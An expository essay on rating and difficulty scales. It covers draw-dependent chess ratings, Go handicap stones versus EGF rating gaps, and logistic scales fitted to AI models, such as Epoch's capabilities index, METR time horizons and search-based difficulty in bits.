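Davidson's model gives two novices and two grandmasters the same chance of a draw if the gap between them is the same. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, tested this on 19,453 international games from 1995 to 2007 between players within 200 points of each other. Draws became more common as the players' average rating rose. Glickman therefore lets $\nu$ vary with the mean strength $m$ of the two players. Leaving aside a separate adjustment for playing White, this amounts to

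$$\nu=e^{\beta_0+\beta_1 m}$$

A positive $\beta_1$ makes draws more likely between stronger players. The ratio of wins to losses still depends only on the gap in strength.

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019, and it clearly outperformed versions with a constant $\nu$. The estimates were $\beta_0=-0.471$ and $\beta_1=0.120$, with strength measured in logits from a rating of 1500. Two players at 1500 should draw 24% of their games. For two players 2 logits higher, at about 1850, Glickman reports 49%, but the model's formula gives 28%.

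These estimates can't simply be extrapolated to near-perfect play. They imply that equal players would draw 95% of their games only at a rating of about 7450, which is 34 logits above 1500. Correspondence chess would need its own parameters. ICCF supplied data and financial support for *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025).

In a model of this kind, if stronger players draw more, every draw is evidence that both players are strong, so a long series of draws alone can raise both ratings. The size of the rise depends on $\beta_1$, and so does the spacing at the top of the list. A federation that adopted such a model would in effect choose that spacing when it chose $\beta_1$.

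### Ratings from wins and losses alone

Another way to avoid draw compression is to leave draws out. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*, suggests treating a drawn game as unfinished and having the players start another. Edwards notes that this was normal in the early nineteenth century, for example in the 1834 matches between La Bourdonnais and McDonnell. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop Komodo, replies that this system is already called WILO, for "wins/losses". He says the gains from extra time do not contract under WILO, and he thinks they may even grow.

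When draws are excluded, the gap between two players is the logarithm of one player's ratio of wins to losses against the other, as in Davidson's model. The Davidson column of the table therefore supports Kaufman's first claim for these engines. It supports the second only weakly, because the gap peaks in the middle of the range.

In the same thread, Ed Schröder posted a rating list that ignores draws. Stockfish 11 is rated 3649, Stockfish 12 is rated 3934 and Stockfish 13 is rated 4098, a gain of about 450 points over two versions. On the ordinary ratings quoted by rebel13.nl, Stockfish 14 is only about 200 points above Stockfish 11. Someone judging whether progress in computer chess was slowing could reach different answers from the two lists.

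Leaving out draws has its own drawbacks. A player who wins one game and draws 999 against a much weaker opponent gets an infinite lead, while one who wins 900 and loses 100 against the same opponent leads by 382 points. Most people would call the second result more impressive. The method also fails when there are no decisive games. If the ICCF championship did end with 126 draws, its players' relative ratings can't be estimated, just as the difficulty of problems that nobody has solved can't be.

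### Whether skill or the result has stopped changing

In the Komodo thread, Dann Corbit calls the shrinking gains a fundamental flaw in the Elo model, because an engine with an hour to think clearly chooses better moves than one with a second. Sven Schüle points out that the ratings keep rising and only the differences get smaller. The exchange leaves open whether the scale distorts a real difference in skill or whether the result of a game gradually stops depending on skill as play approaches perfection.

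Rating gaps between near-perfect players can shrink or stay large depending on how draws are counted. Suppose one player makes a losing mistake in 10% of games, a second in 1% and a third in 0.1%. A player wins when only the opponent makes such a mistake, and all other games are draws. If draws are ignored, the second player beats the first by at least 10 to 1, and the third beats the second by at least 10 to 1, so both gaps are at least 400 points. If draws count as half a win, as on the ordinary scale, the gaps are 31 and 3 points. A perfect player would be only a third of a point above the third player on the ordinary scale, but infinitely far above if draws are ignored.

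If skill means avoiding mistakes, the ordinary scale doesn't show the tenfold improvement at each step. If it means scoring points from the normal starting position, the improvement beyond the second player is real but adds almost no points. The results alone can't show which meaning is right.

Engine testers can make differences in strength visible again by starting games from unbalanced positions. A participant in the Lichess discussion explains that TCEC, a championship for engines, chooses openings in which one side has an advantage of about one pawn and a win is about as likely as a draw. The engines play each opening once from each side. If one engine wins from the better side and draws from the worse side, at least one engine has made a mistake. The same participant says that with an advantage of 0.8 pawns, nearly every pair of games would end with equal scores.

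This is good evidence that the top engines still differ in skill when balanced openings produce mostly draws. But the size of the rating gap depends on which openings testers choose, and no choice is the natural one.

The same problem affects attempts to find the highest possible rating. One participant in *Doubling of time control* first fitted a curve with no ceiling to Komodo's gains from eight doublings, but it overshot the total gain by 195 points. The participant then added a ceiling to improve the fit, which put the ceiling 863 points above Komodo's rating at the starting speed. Another participant, Kai Laskos, guessed in the same thread that at 3700 to 3800 on CCRL, another engine rating list, Komodo would gain nothing from extra time and would draw every game against itself.

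In November 2020, after Stockfish 12 had reached about 3700 with 13 losses in 1,390 fast games, Laskos withdrew his general claims about a rating limit. He said that a perfect engine has no single rating, because its results depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws. An engine that never makes a losing move but doesn't set traps might draw with many weaker engines and finish below an imperfect rival that beats them. Another perfect engine might set traps so well that its rating would have no upper limit.

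Peter Berger describes a similar effect with current programs in *Real engine ELO* (2026). When he matches the latest engines against the much older Crafty in slow games, Crafty nearly always gets at least one draw in about ten games. One draw in ten limits the stronger engine to a 95% score and a rating lead of 512 points, however few mistakes it makes.

### Wrong answer keys on a problem set

Problem sets have no draws, but faulty items can have the same effect. Suppose one solver gets 99.9% of equally difficult, sound problems right and another gets 99.99%, making a tenth as many mistakes. Their abilities are 6.9 and 9.2 logits above the difficulty of the problems, so the gap between them is 2.3 logits, or 400 Elo points.

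If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, so that correct answers to those problems count as failures, the measured success rates become 98.90% and 98.99%, or 4.50 and 4.59 logits. The gap is then about 0.09 logits, or 15 Elo points. Even a perfect solver would score only 99%, or 4.60 logits.

Rasch's method of counting only the problems that exactly one solver gets right can undo this, just as a rating without draws counts only decisive games. Both solvers fail the problems with wrong answer keys, so those problems drop out. If the solvers' mistakes are independent, problems that only the stronger solver gets right should be about ten times as common as problems that only the weaker one gets right, which gives the gap of 2.3 logits again.

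However, the method needs a very large problem set. With 100,000 problems, the stronger solver would solve about 99 that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one would solve about 10 that the stronger one misses. With 1,000 problems, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.1, so the two solvers will often get exactly the same problems right.

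## Rating gaps compared with handicaps in Go and chess

Long before Elo ratings, Go and chess players expressed differences in strength by the head start that makes a game even. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board, while in chess the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. Nineteenth-century chess players graded amateurs this way, calling one a "rook player" and another a "pawn and move player".

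A handicap scale doesn't depend on a link function, because it only uses games that both players win equally often, so it can be used to check rating gaps. Suppose A and B are evenly matched when A gives up a knight, and C and D are evenly matched when C does. If a knight adds the same amount to every player's strength, A should beat B without the handicap as often as C beats D, whatever the true link function is.

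Larry Kaufman, who has played many knight-odds games against his students, doubted in 2008 that a knight handicap offsets the same Elo gap at every level. Rated about 2400, he broke even when giving a knight to students rated about 1800, and he guessed that a player rated 1100 could do the same against one rated 900. Without the handicap, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 3% in the first pairing and 24% in the second.

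### One rank in the European Go ratings

Go has far more systematic records than chess. Its ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards, and by tradition each rank of difference is worth roughly one handicap stone. The European Go Federation (EGF) puts 1 dan at 2100 rating points and spaces the ranks 100 points apart, so 11 kyu is 1000 and 7 dan is 2700.

The European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system* assumes that a stone is worth 100 points at every level, and credits a player who receives $H$ stones with $100(H-0.5)$ extra points. The half stone is subtracted because a one-stone handicap only removes the compensation White normally gets for moving second. A player rated 1850 who takes five stones therefore counts as 2300.

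The chance of winning, by contrast, varies with level. Until April 2021, the system converted a lead of $D$ rating points into log-odds of $D/a$, where $a$ fell from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan. A 20-kyu player had a 37.8% chance of beating someone one rank stronger, a 1-dan player had 26.9% and a 7-dan player 19.3%. The explanation given in the database is that stronger players play more consistently.

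These gaps were not additive, because the formula used only the weaker player's $a$. For players rated 2000 and 2400, it gave log-odds of 400/105, or 3.8 logits, but the log-odds for the four one-rank steps between them summed to 4.1.

They also fitted the results poorly. De Vos (2017), in *Revised European go ratings*, compared the system's predictions with almost 900,000 games and found that the expected odds were about twice the observed odds, except near 20 kyu and 7 dan. The federation then set up a commission, for which de Vos did the analysis. Its report, the European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020), drew on 20 years of results and proposed $a=(3200-R)/6$ for a player rated $R$. Adding up $1/a$ along the scale gives each player a position in logits:

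$$B(R)=\int\frac{6}{3200-R}\,dR=-6\ln(3200-R)$$

The log-odds of a game are now the difference between two such positions, so the gaps add up exactly. One rank, starting from $R$, is worth

$$6\ln\frac{3200-R}{3100-R}$$

logits. This grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at $R=3100$, where the next rank up is 3200. A player at 3200 would beat everyone below every time.

The commission called these constants interim. *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, which de Vos wrote as gennan (2020) in July 2020, described a ceiling at 13 dan (3300 points). The new system came into force in April 2021, and the third-party software *skillratings 0.29.0* (Docs.rs) implements it as $-7\ln(3300-R)$. The table gives the value of one rank under all three versions, with the weaker player's chance of winning in brackets.

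| Starting rating | Old table | Proposal of 2020 | Constants 7 and 3300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 (11 kyu) | 0.65 logits (34%) | 0.28 (43%) | 0.31 (42%) |
| 2100 (1 dan) | 1.00 (27%) | 0.57 (36%) | 0.61 (35%) |
| 2700 (7 dan) | 1.43 (19%) | 1.34 (21%) | 1.28 (22%) |
| 3000 (10 dan) | 1.43 (19%) | 4.16 (1.5%) | 2.84 (5.5%) |
| 3100 (11 dan) | 1.43 (19%) | infinite | 4.85 (0.8%) |

With the newer constants, a rank at 7 dan is worth about four times as many logits as a rank at 11 kyu. The commission also states in its report that a 5-dan player beats someone one grade stronger around 20% of the time, but its own formula gives 28% at 5 dan and reaches 20% only at about 7 dan.

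### Elo points per stone

Other Go data suggest the same, though the values vary widely. Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* lists estimates of how many Elo points one stone is worth, but Labelle warns that their reliability is hard to judge.

| Players | Elo points per stone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Around 4 kyu | about 50 | Rating rules of the Go server IGS |
| 30 to 5 kyu | 148 | Rating formula of the Go server KGS |
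| 2 dan and above | 226 | Same |
| 2 to 6 dan on KGS | 153 | Programs playing with four handicap stones |
| 6 to 10 dan on KGS | about 187 | Same |
| Professionals | 302 | Compensation for moving second |

The estimate for professionals is based on White's compensation points rather than handicap stones. Changing the compensation by one point shifts Black's share of wins by 3.1 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 53.1% equals 21.6 Elo points, and Labelle assumes that a stone is worth 14 points of compensation, which gives 302 Elo points per stone. Labelle calls this "bold extrapolation", since it assumes that the fourteenth point shifts the log-odds as much as the first.

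DeepMind's AlphaGo team, by contrast, treated a handicap stone as worth the same number of Elo points at all levels. A caption in the team's *Nature* paper gives 230 points per stone, while a keynote talk about the program equated one stone with a 75% chance of winning, which is 191 points. The American Go Association also uses a constant, of about 270 points.

Labelle guesses that the AlphaGo team dealt only with professional-level play and so never saw its constant fail. This fits the European formula, in which a rank is worth 54 Elo points at a rating of 1000, 191 at about 2610, and 230 at about 2720, which is close to the 2700 rating that the federation assigns to a new professional. The four-stone results in the table, also from the AlphaGo paper, show the value rising with strength, but they involve only three programs.

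### Elo points per pawn

For chess, Labelle fitted this curve to the value of a one-pawn handicap between players rated around $R$:

$$\text{Elo per pawn}=26.59\,e^{R/1020}$$

A pawn is worth 71 rating points at a rating of 1000, 189 at 2000 and 414 at 2800, so its value doubles about every 700 points. The data behind the curve are thin, consisting of some of Kaufman's estimates and the results of matches played at material or draw odds, some between humans and computers. Labelle says only that the curve was fitted "as best as I could".

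Kaufman's later estimates are lower at the top. In 2024 he judged that a pawn handicap makes a rapid game even between Magnus Carlsen, whom he rated at 2900, and a player rated 2600. That gap is 300 points, while Labelle's curve gives 394 at the midpoint. Kaufman also thinks a three-minute game needs about twice the handicap of a slow game between the same players, so a single curve can't be right for all speeds.

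The curve also implies a limit that Labelle does not discuss. If each further pawn costs exponentially more Elo points, the pawns between a player and an infinite rating add up to a finite number:

$$\int_R^\infty \frac{dr}{26.59\,e^{r/1020}}=\frac{1020}{26.59\,e^{R/1020}}$$

On this curve, the largest handicap that an opponent of any strength could give a player and still break even is 1,020 divided by the value of a pawn at the player's rating. For a player rated 2400, that is 3.6 pawns.

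Recent games suggest that the curve's limit of 3.6 pawns is too low. In November 2025, 19 strong players played handicap versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero in Jerusalem. Kaufman concluded that in slow games Leela without a rook is about equal to a human rated 2400. He values that handicap at about four pawns, or a bit more. These versions of Leela specialise in playing with missing pieces, so they may get more from a bad position than an ordinary engine of the same rating would, but the curve is still unreliable at the top.

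### Whether faulty ratings could produce the curve

Wrong ratings also change the apparent value of a rank. A participant in the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented* gives an invented example in which the lower-rated player wins 20% of games between players 200 points apart. If a fifth of those pairs are really equal in strength, the lower-rated player wins only 12.5% of games in the remaining pairs. The real gap in those pairs is then 1.9 logits, rather than the 1.4 calculated from all the games.

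The same participant later simulated ordinary rating fluctuations, which have a standard deviation of 44 points at a rating of 2000, and found that their effect on the curve was negligible. Players with badly outdated ratings could still bias the curve, especially in mismatched games. For those games, the commission's formula fixes the curve's shape in advance, and the participant would like to see how well it matches the actual results.

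Someone who worked on the fit replies that logistic regression and simpler methods gave basically the same answer. They also acknowledge a circularity, since analysts estimate the formula from rating gaps and the formula itself affects the ratings.

Tournament pairing is another possible cause of the mismatch. In the thread *Revised European go ratings*, de Vos describes a document, apparently from 2001, by Aleš Cieply, who created the original system. Cieply had found the same mismatch in games from 1996 to 2001 and fitted it with $1/a=7/(3300-R)$, the constants the federation adopted two decades later. But he blamed the McMahon system, which gives players a starting score based on rank and then pairs those with similar scores. Under that system, a player who meets a lower-ranked opponent is often having a bad tournament, while the opponent is having a good one.

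These biases could change the size of the trend, but they are less likely to have created it, since the KGS formula and Kaufman's knight-odds games also show a rise. The evidence is poor at the bottom of the European scale. For years the system entered every player below 20 kyu as 20 kyu, so Labelle disregards the results below about 12 kyu.

The handicaps may not be stable either. Sensei's Library's *Forum for Tournament Simulation* reports tentatively that win rates in games with full handicap varied substantially over time for players at 10, 13 and 15 kyu. De Vos had not analysed the handicap games when he presented his revised ratings in 2017. The claim that 100 points equal one stone at every level therefore rests largely on players' declared ranks. De Vos assumes that many players base these ranks on casual handicap games at their clubs.

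### What two disagreeing scales can show

Suppose that 100 points do equal one stone, and let $x$ be a player's distance from the 3300 ceiling, measured in ranks. With the newer constants, the odds that the stronger player wins become

$$\left(\frac{x_{\text{weaker}}}{x_{\text{stronger}}}\right)^{7}$$

The handicap two players need depends on the difference between their values of $x$, the number of ranks below the ceiling, while the log-odds of winning depend on the ratio. A player 10 ranks below the ceiling beats one 12 ranks below in 78% of games, and a player 5 ranks below beats one 6 ranks below equally often. The first pair needs a two-rank handicap, but the second needs only one.

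If ratings and handicaps both measured the same quantity in equal steps, a graph of one against the other would be a straight line. The graph is a curve, so at most one of them can have equal steps of that quantity. Choosing another link function would not straighten it, because games without a handicap place the players on an additive scale that is unique apart from its zero and unit. On that scale, a handicap stone corresponds to a larger gap between strong players than between weak ones.

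This does not show which scale has unequal steps. Stones may represent equal amounts of skill, with results becoming less random as players improve, which would fit the database's remark about consistency. A logit would then represent less skill near the top than lower down. Alternatively, logits may represent equal amounts of skill, and a stone may be worth more to strong players because they waste less of the advantage. Skill might also be something else, such as the number of positions a player judges correctly, that neither scale measures in equal steps.

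The European Go ratings are in effect an example of Lord's objection that rescaling need not change any prediction. Equal rating gaps are meant to represent equal handicaps, so the odds of winning for a given gap vary along the scale. Chess federations instead fix the odds for a given gap, and the equivalent handicap varies.

Only handicap games could provide a reason to prefer handicaps to rating gaps. Suppose A and B are evenly matched when A gives B three ranks' worth of stones, and B and C are evenly matched when B gives C three. If stones add up, A and C should be evenly matched when A gives C six. This test only requires finding the handicaps that make games even. Passing it would show that stones are a consistent unit of head start, but equal numbers of stones could still represent unequal amounts of skill.

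Chess handicaps are harder to treat as units because the pieces do not keep their usual values. The textbook values are three pawns for a knight and five for a rook, but Kaufman puts the knight at about three and the rook at about four at the start of a game.

### Ranks that nobody has played for

The steepest part of the European curve lies above the ratings that most of the evidence covers. De Vos puts top European players at about 2800. The most serious class of tournament does not allow handicaps in its top group. Professional grades are no substitute, because they do not correspond to handicap stones and the database provisionally spaces them only 30 points apart.

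The ceiling comes from extending a straight line for $a$ until it reaches zero. The old table follows the line $(4100-R)/20$, which would put the ceiling at 4100, but the system held $a$ at 70 above a rating of 2700 and so had no ceiling. The two newer versions differ by at most about 12% at the three ratings up to 2700 in the table, but at 3000 one rank is worth 4.16 logits in one version and 2.84 in the other. Ordinary tournament results can hardly distinguish the two versions.

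*2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021), an announcement by the Online Go Server (OGS), uses a different kind of formula that has no ceiling. It sets a player's rank to $23.15\ln(R/525)$, where $R$ is the player's rating on the server's own scale. Each additional rank multiplies the rating by 1.044, so a rank is worth 44 points at a rating of 1000 and 88 at 2000, and this value keeps growing with the rating without ever becoming infinite.

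De Vos assumes that a rating of 3300 roughly corresponds to perfect play. On that assumption, a perfect player could give three or four stones to a world champion of about 10 dan, and the best AI programs would be about 12 dan. The commission never discussed an upper limit. Labelle mentions a traditional estimate that also puts perfect play about three ranks above the top professionals, but it is a guess by Go players.

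Suppose a program is 1,000 Elo points stronger than a 10-dan champion. It is 4.3 ranks ahead using AlphaGo's constant of 230 points per stone, but 1.7 ranks ahead using the European constants of 7 and 3300. Handicap matches between such a program and top professionals could show which figure is more accurate, given enough games at several handicaps to find the point where both sides win equally often.

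The same method could not distinguish two perfect players or measure the value of a handicap stone between them. Neither player would make mistakes, so an advantage would decide every game if it were large enough to win and would otherwise not affect the result.

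## Logistic scales fitted to AI models

Go players and chess engines get their ratings from head-to-head games, while researchers usually test language models on fixed sets of problems. Several groups have turned such results into scales. Depending on the scale, an equal step represents the same change in log-odds, the same factor of human working time, or the same factor of search effort. Some uses of these scales depend on equal steps far more than others.

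### Difficulty bins from thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, asked whether training a language model on easy problems improves it on hard ones, and the reverse. Earlier studies had given conflicting answers, and most had relied on human judgments of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from models' results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for benchmark scores. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each of six problem sets, which include school science and mathematics questions. Each set contains between 756 and 12,032 problems, and between 4,354 and 5,870 models had attempted it.

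They then sorted each set by difficulty and cut it into ten bins of equal size. They trained a model on one bin at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared its accuracy before and after training. They repeated this with seven models from two families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

Training on one bin helped less on bins further away in difficulty, and on distant bins the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of questions from many subjects, training on the easiest bin helped on other easy bins but much less on bins from the middle of the range upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest problems lowered accuracy on the easy ones. One exception was the school mathematics set GSM8K, where the Qwen models generalised moderately well, though the Llama models mostly did not.

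All these findings would be the same under any change of scale that preserves order. Cubing every difficulty would put the same problems in the same bins, so the training runs and their results would be identical. The logistic curve also makes little difference, because if every model attempts every problem in a set, the Rasch model ranks the problems by how many models solved them. A simple count would therefore produce nearly the same bins.

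The finding about larger gaps also holds, as long as one gap contains the other. The gap from the easiest bin to the sixth contains the gap from the easiest to the fourth, so it is larger on any scale that keeps the order. But counting bins is not enough to compare gaps in different places. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the average problem in the hardest bin is 0.71 standard deviations above the average problem in the bin below it, while neighbouring bins in the middle are only 0.25 standard deviations apart. Accuracy could therefore fall more steeply at the top just because the difference in difficulty between bins is larger there.

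The difficulties of problems that no model solved again depend on a prior. Binning also hides this dependence, because these problems end up in the hardest bin whatever difficulty the prior gives them. Any problems with wrong answer keys end up there too.

A scale fitted to language models may not continue the human one. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates for the models with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and answer length. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and many were near zero or negative. If these measures reflect what people find hard, the human and model scales put problems in different orders, and no rescaling can reconcile them. However, grade levels and answer lengths are only stand-ins for human success rates, which the study did not have.

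### Epoch's index and the acceleration of 2024

Claims about the speed of progress require a scale with equal intervals. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per AI model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the scores of models tested on several of them. A model gets a higher ECI score if it does well on harder benchmarks.

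Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

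The best models of April 2024 scored about 127. Suppose that a point above 127 stands for only 0.54 of a point below it, which is 8.3 divided by 15.5. (The rounded figure of 90% gives 0.53.) We can convert each score $x$ above 127 to

$$x' = 127 + 0.54\,(x-127)$$

and leave the lower scores alone.

| Model | Release | ECI | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 127.1 |
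| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 135.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 139.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 141.6 |

On the rescaled index, the fitted record rises by 8.3 points a year throughout, so the acceleration disappears. The models keep their order and, as in Lord's objection, every predicted benchmark score can stay the same.

Epoch AI tested whether the bend could be due to chance by resampling the 17 record-setting scores. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. This is fair evidence of a bend in the index, but it doesn't show whether the index has equal intervals. The 90% interval for the acceleration is wide, with the later slope between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. For the acceleration to disappear, a later point would have to be worth 0.77 of an earlier point at the low end of that range and 0.32 at the high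 end.

Epoch AI calls its ECI scale linear and says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It describes the absolute values as arbitrary but treats relative changes in slope as meaningful, which is right only if the zero and the unit are the only arbitrary parts of the scale. It adds that other quantities people care about need not be linear in ECI points. *General capability*, a forum post about measures of AI progress, disputes the claim of equal intervals. It compares ECI points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions, so the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

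A second measure of progress can provide a check, as handicaps did for Go ratings. Epoch found a similar break in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon's logarithm grew about 40% faster after October 2024. If we treat that logarithm as the standard, a later ECI point is worth roughly 1.4/1.85, or 0.76, of an earlier one. On that assumption, part of the index's acceleration comes from its spacing and the rest is real.

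Individual models suggest a larger change, but the evidence is weak. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5, the horizon in Epoch's table doubled about once every 5.2 ECI points, close to Epoch's rule of thumb of 5 points. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, it doubled about once every 2.7 points. On these figures, a later point corresponds to about half as many doublings as an earlier one, which would be enough to cancel the acceleration. However, the two sources used different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that model's ECI scores range from 101 to 122. Doublings of the horizon also may not be equal steps in capability.

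The slope changed at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later estimated that the record has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that a separate straight line for each type of model best described three of its four measures. If reasoning models have a different discrimination, the unit may have changed along with the population, as it did when machines replaced humans in the earlier example.

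Some comparisons of how fast models improve do not require equal intervals, because one range of scores lies inside the other. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1 came out three months apart and score 136.4 and 142.3. Among models without extended reasoning, GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 in February 2025 and Kimi K2 scored 140.4 five months later. The second pair's range lies inside the first pair's, so the reasoning models improved more in less time on any scale that keeps the order. However, each score is uncertain by several points, so these four models are only weak evidence that reasoning models improved faster.

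### METR's time horizons

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its suite contains about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours, and each AI model usually attempts each task eight times. If $t$ is the task's length and $h$ the model's 50% time horizon, METR assumes that

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long, or 3.4 doublings, and the log-odds of success are lower there by $\ln 4$, or 1.39 logits. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers this model's log-odds by about 0.4 logits, which divides its odds of success by 1.5.

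Equal steps on this scale are equal ratios of working time by definition, but we need data to tell whether every doubling lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount.

The slope is shallower than it would be if each task were a chain of equal steps, like the ten-step item, and a model had the same small chance of failing at each one. In that case, the model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, it is less than a tenth. Some tasks may be much harder for the model than their length implies, and others much easier.

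When a 50% horizon falls in the middle of the task suite, its estimate barely depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because tasks on both sides constrain it. The shape matters more at the upper edge of the suite, where there are few longer tasks to constrain the fit.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon in METR's analysis. METR tested how the estimate would change if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon changed substantially.

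A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons of earlier models changed less, so the measured pace of progress changed too.

METR then tried other curves. One caps the success probability at 99.5%, to allow for careless failures on trivial tasks. The Cauchy curve has much thicker tails than the logistic, and the Weibull curve treats failure at a task like death in a survival study. METR also tried several methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and 80% horizons differed by a factor of 2. The Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions did about equally well at predicting results on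 tasks left out of the fit, so the data do not show that one shape is best.

The choice matters much more for longer tasks. The table shows three curves that all pass through the two horizons of Opus 4.5.

| Length of task | Logistic | Cauchy | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 26% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 15% | 16% | 5% |
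| 1,000 hours | 4.2% | 9.9% | 0.01% |

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curves are still fairly close at that length. At 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, the highest prediction is roughly 700 times the lowest. In the logistic column, 100 and 200 hours are as many logits apart as one and two hours, but only because the formula adds the same number of logits for every doubling of task length.

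The formula with a separate $\beta$ for each model also fails to give an additive scale. Suppose one model has a horizon of five hours and loses 0.4 logits per doubling, while another has a horizon of four hours and loses 0.8. The second model succeeds more often on one-hour tasks (83% against 72%), but the first succeeds more often on 16-hour tasks (34% against 17%). The order of the models therefore depends on the task, which violates independence.

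If all models share one slope (discrimination), METR's formula becomes a Rasch model, with $\beta\ln h$ as the ability and $\beta\ln t$ as the difficulty. METR compared versions with shared and separate slopes by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each version to the rest and predicting the missing results. The shared-slope version predicted best on both error measures. This is evidence that language models may share one slope, but that version may have predicted best only because separate slopes are hard to estimate. METR did not test whether the slope differs between tasks.

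Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the true time. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, which is less accurate. The tasks that appear longest probably include many overestimates. One rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, but only by 6% if all models share a slope.

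A few tasks can also move the top of the scale. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference comes from a few tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. A comparison between models at this level therefore depends heavily on which tasks they attempt, contrary to Rasch's requirement.

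By May 2026, METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help only if people could complete them. A problem that no human can solve has no human completion time, so METR's scale has no natural extension beyond the human range.

### Difficulty in bits of search

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025) describes latent scales, which are inferred from solvers' results, as arbitrary. One alternative is to define an item's difficulty without using anyone's results, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) does in *Artificiality's First Exam* for a test in which the solver continues a sequence. The measure is in bits, and Hernández-Orallo claims it is a ratio scale, with a true zero.

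It builds on a result by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Suppose a computer searches for a program that solves a problem. It tries all possible programs, gradually allowing them more time. If a program $p$ of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in $\tau$ steps, the search needs at most about $2^{\ell}\tau$ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is $\ell+\log_2\tau$. Levin's measure, called $Kt$, is the smallest value of this sum over all programs that solve the problem.

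Hernández-Orallo replaces the computer with a small language model, called the reference machine, and the programs with hints in ordinary language. The cost of a hint $p$ depends on the probability that the machine assigns to it after reading the start of the sequence, $x$. The difficulty is then

$$Kt=\min_p\left\{-\log_2 P(p\mid x)+\log_2\tau\right\}$$

where the minimum covers the hints that lead the machine to the right continuation, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it uses to get there. Each extra bit doubles the search, so equal gaps are equal factors of search effort.

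One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. Its first 13 terms include only four of the five tastes. The reference machine, Qwen3-14B, failed both without a hint and with the 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes". It succeeded with the 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes" and used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits. The item's difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits.

This figure is an upper bound, because a shorter hint might also work, and two shorter hints for this item were not tested. Upper bounds on two difficulties do not bound the gap between them. If the best hints found so far put two items at 200 and 300 bits, a better search might lower the second to 190 and reverse their order. The error could also grow with difficulty, if short hints are harder to find for complicated rules.

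### What twelve models can show about a bit

Hernández-Orallo started with 151 generated items and kept those that passed several checks, including that no other rule of similar complexity continued the sequence differently. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 items remained. Twelve language models attempted each item three times and had to get the next five terms right.

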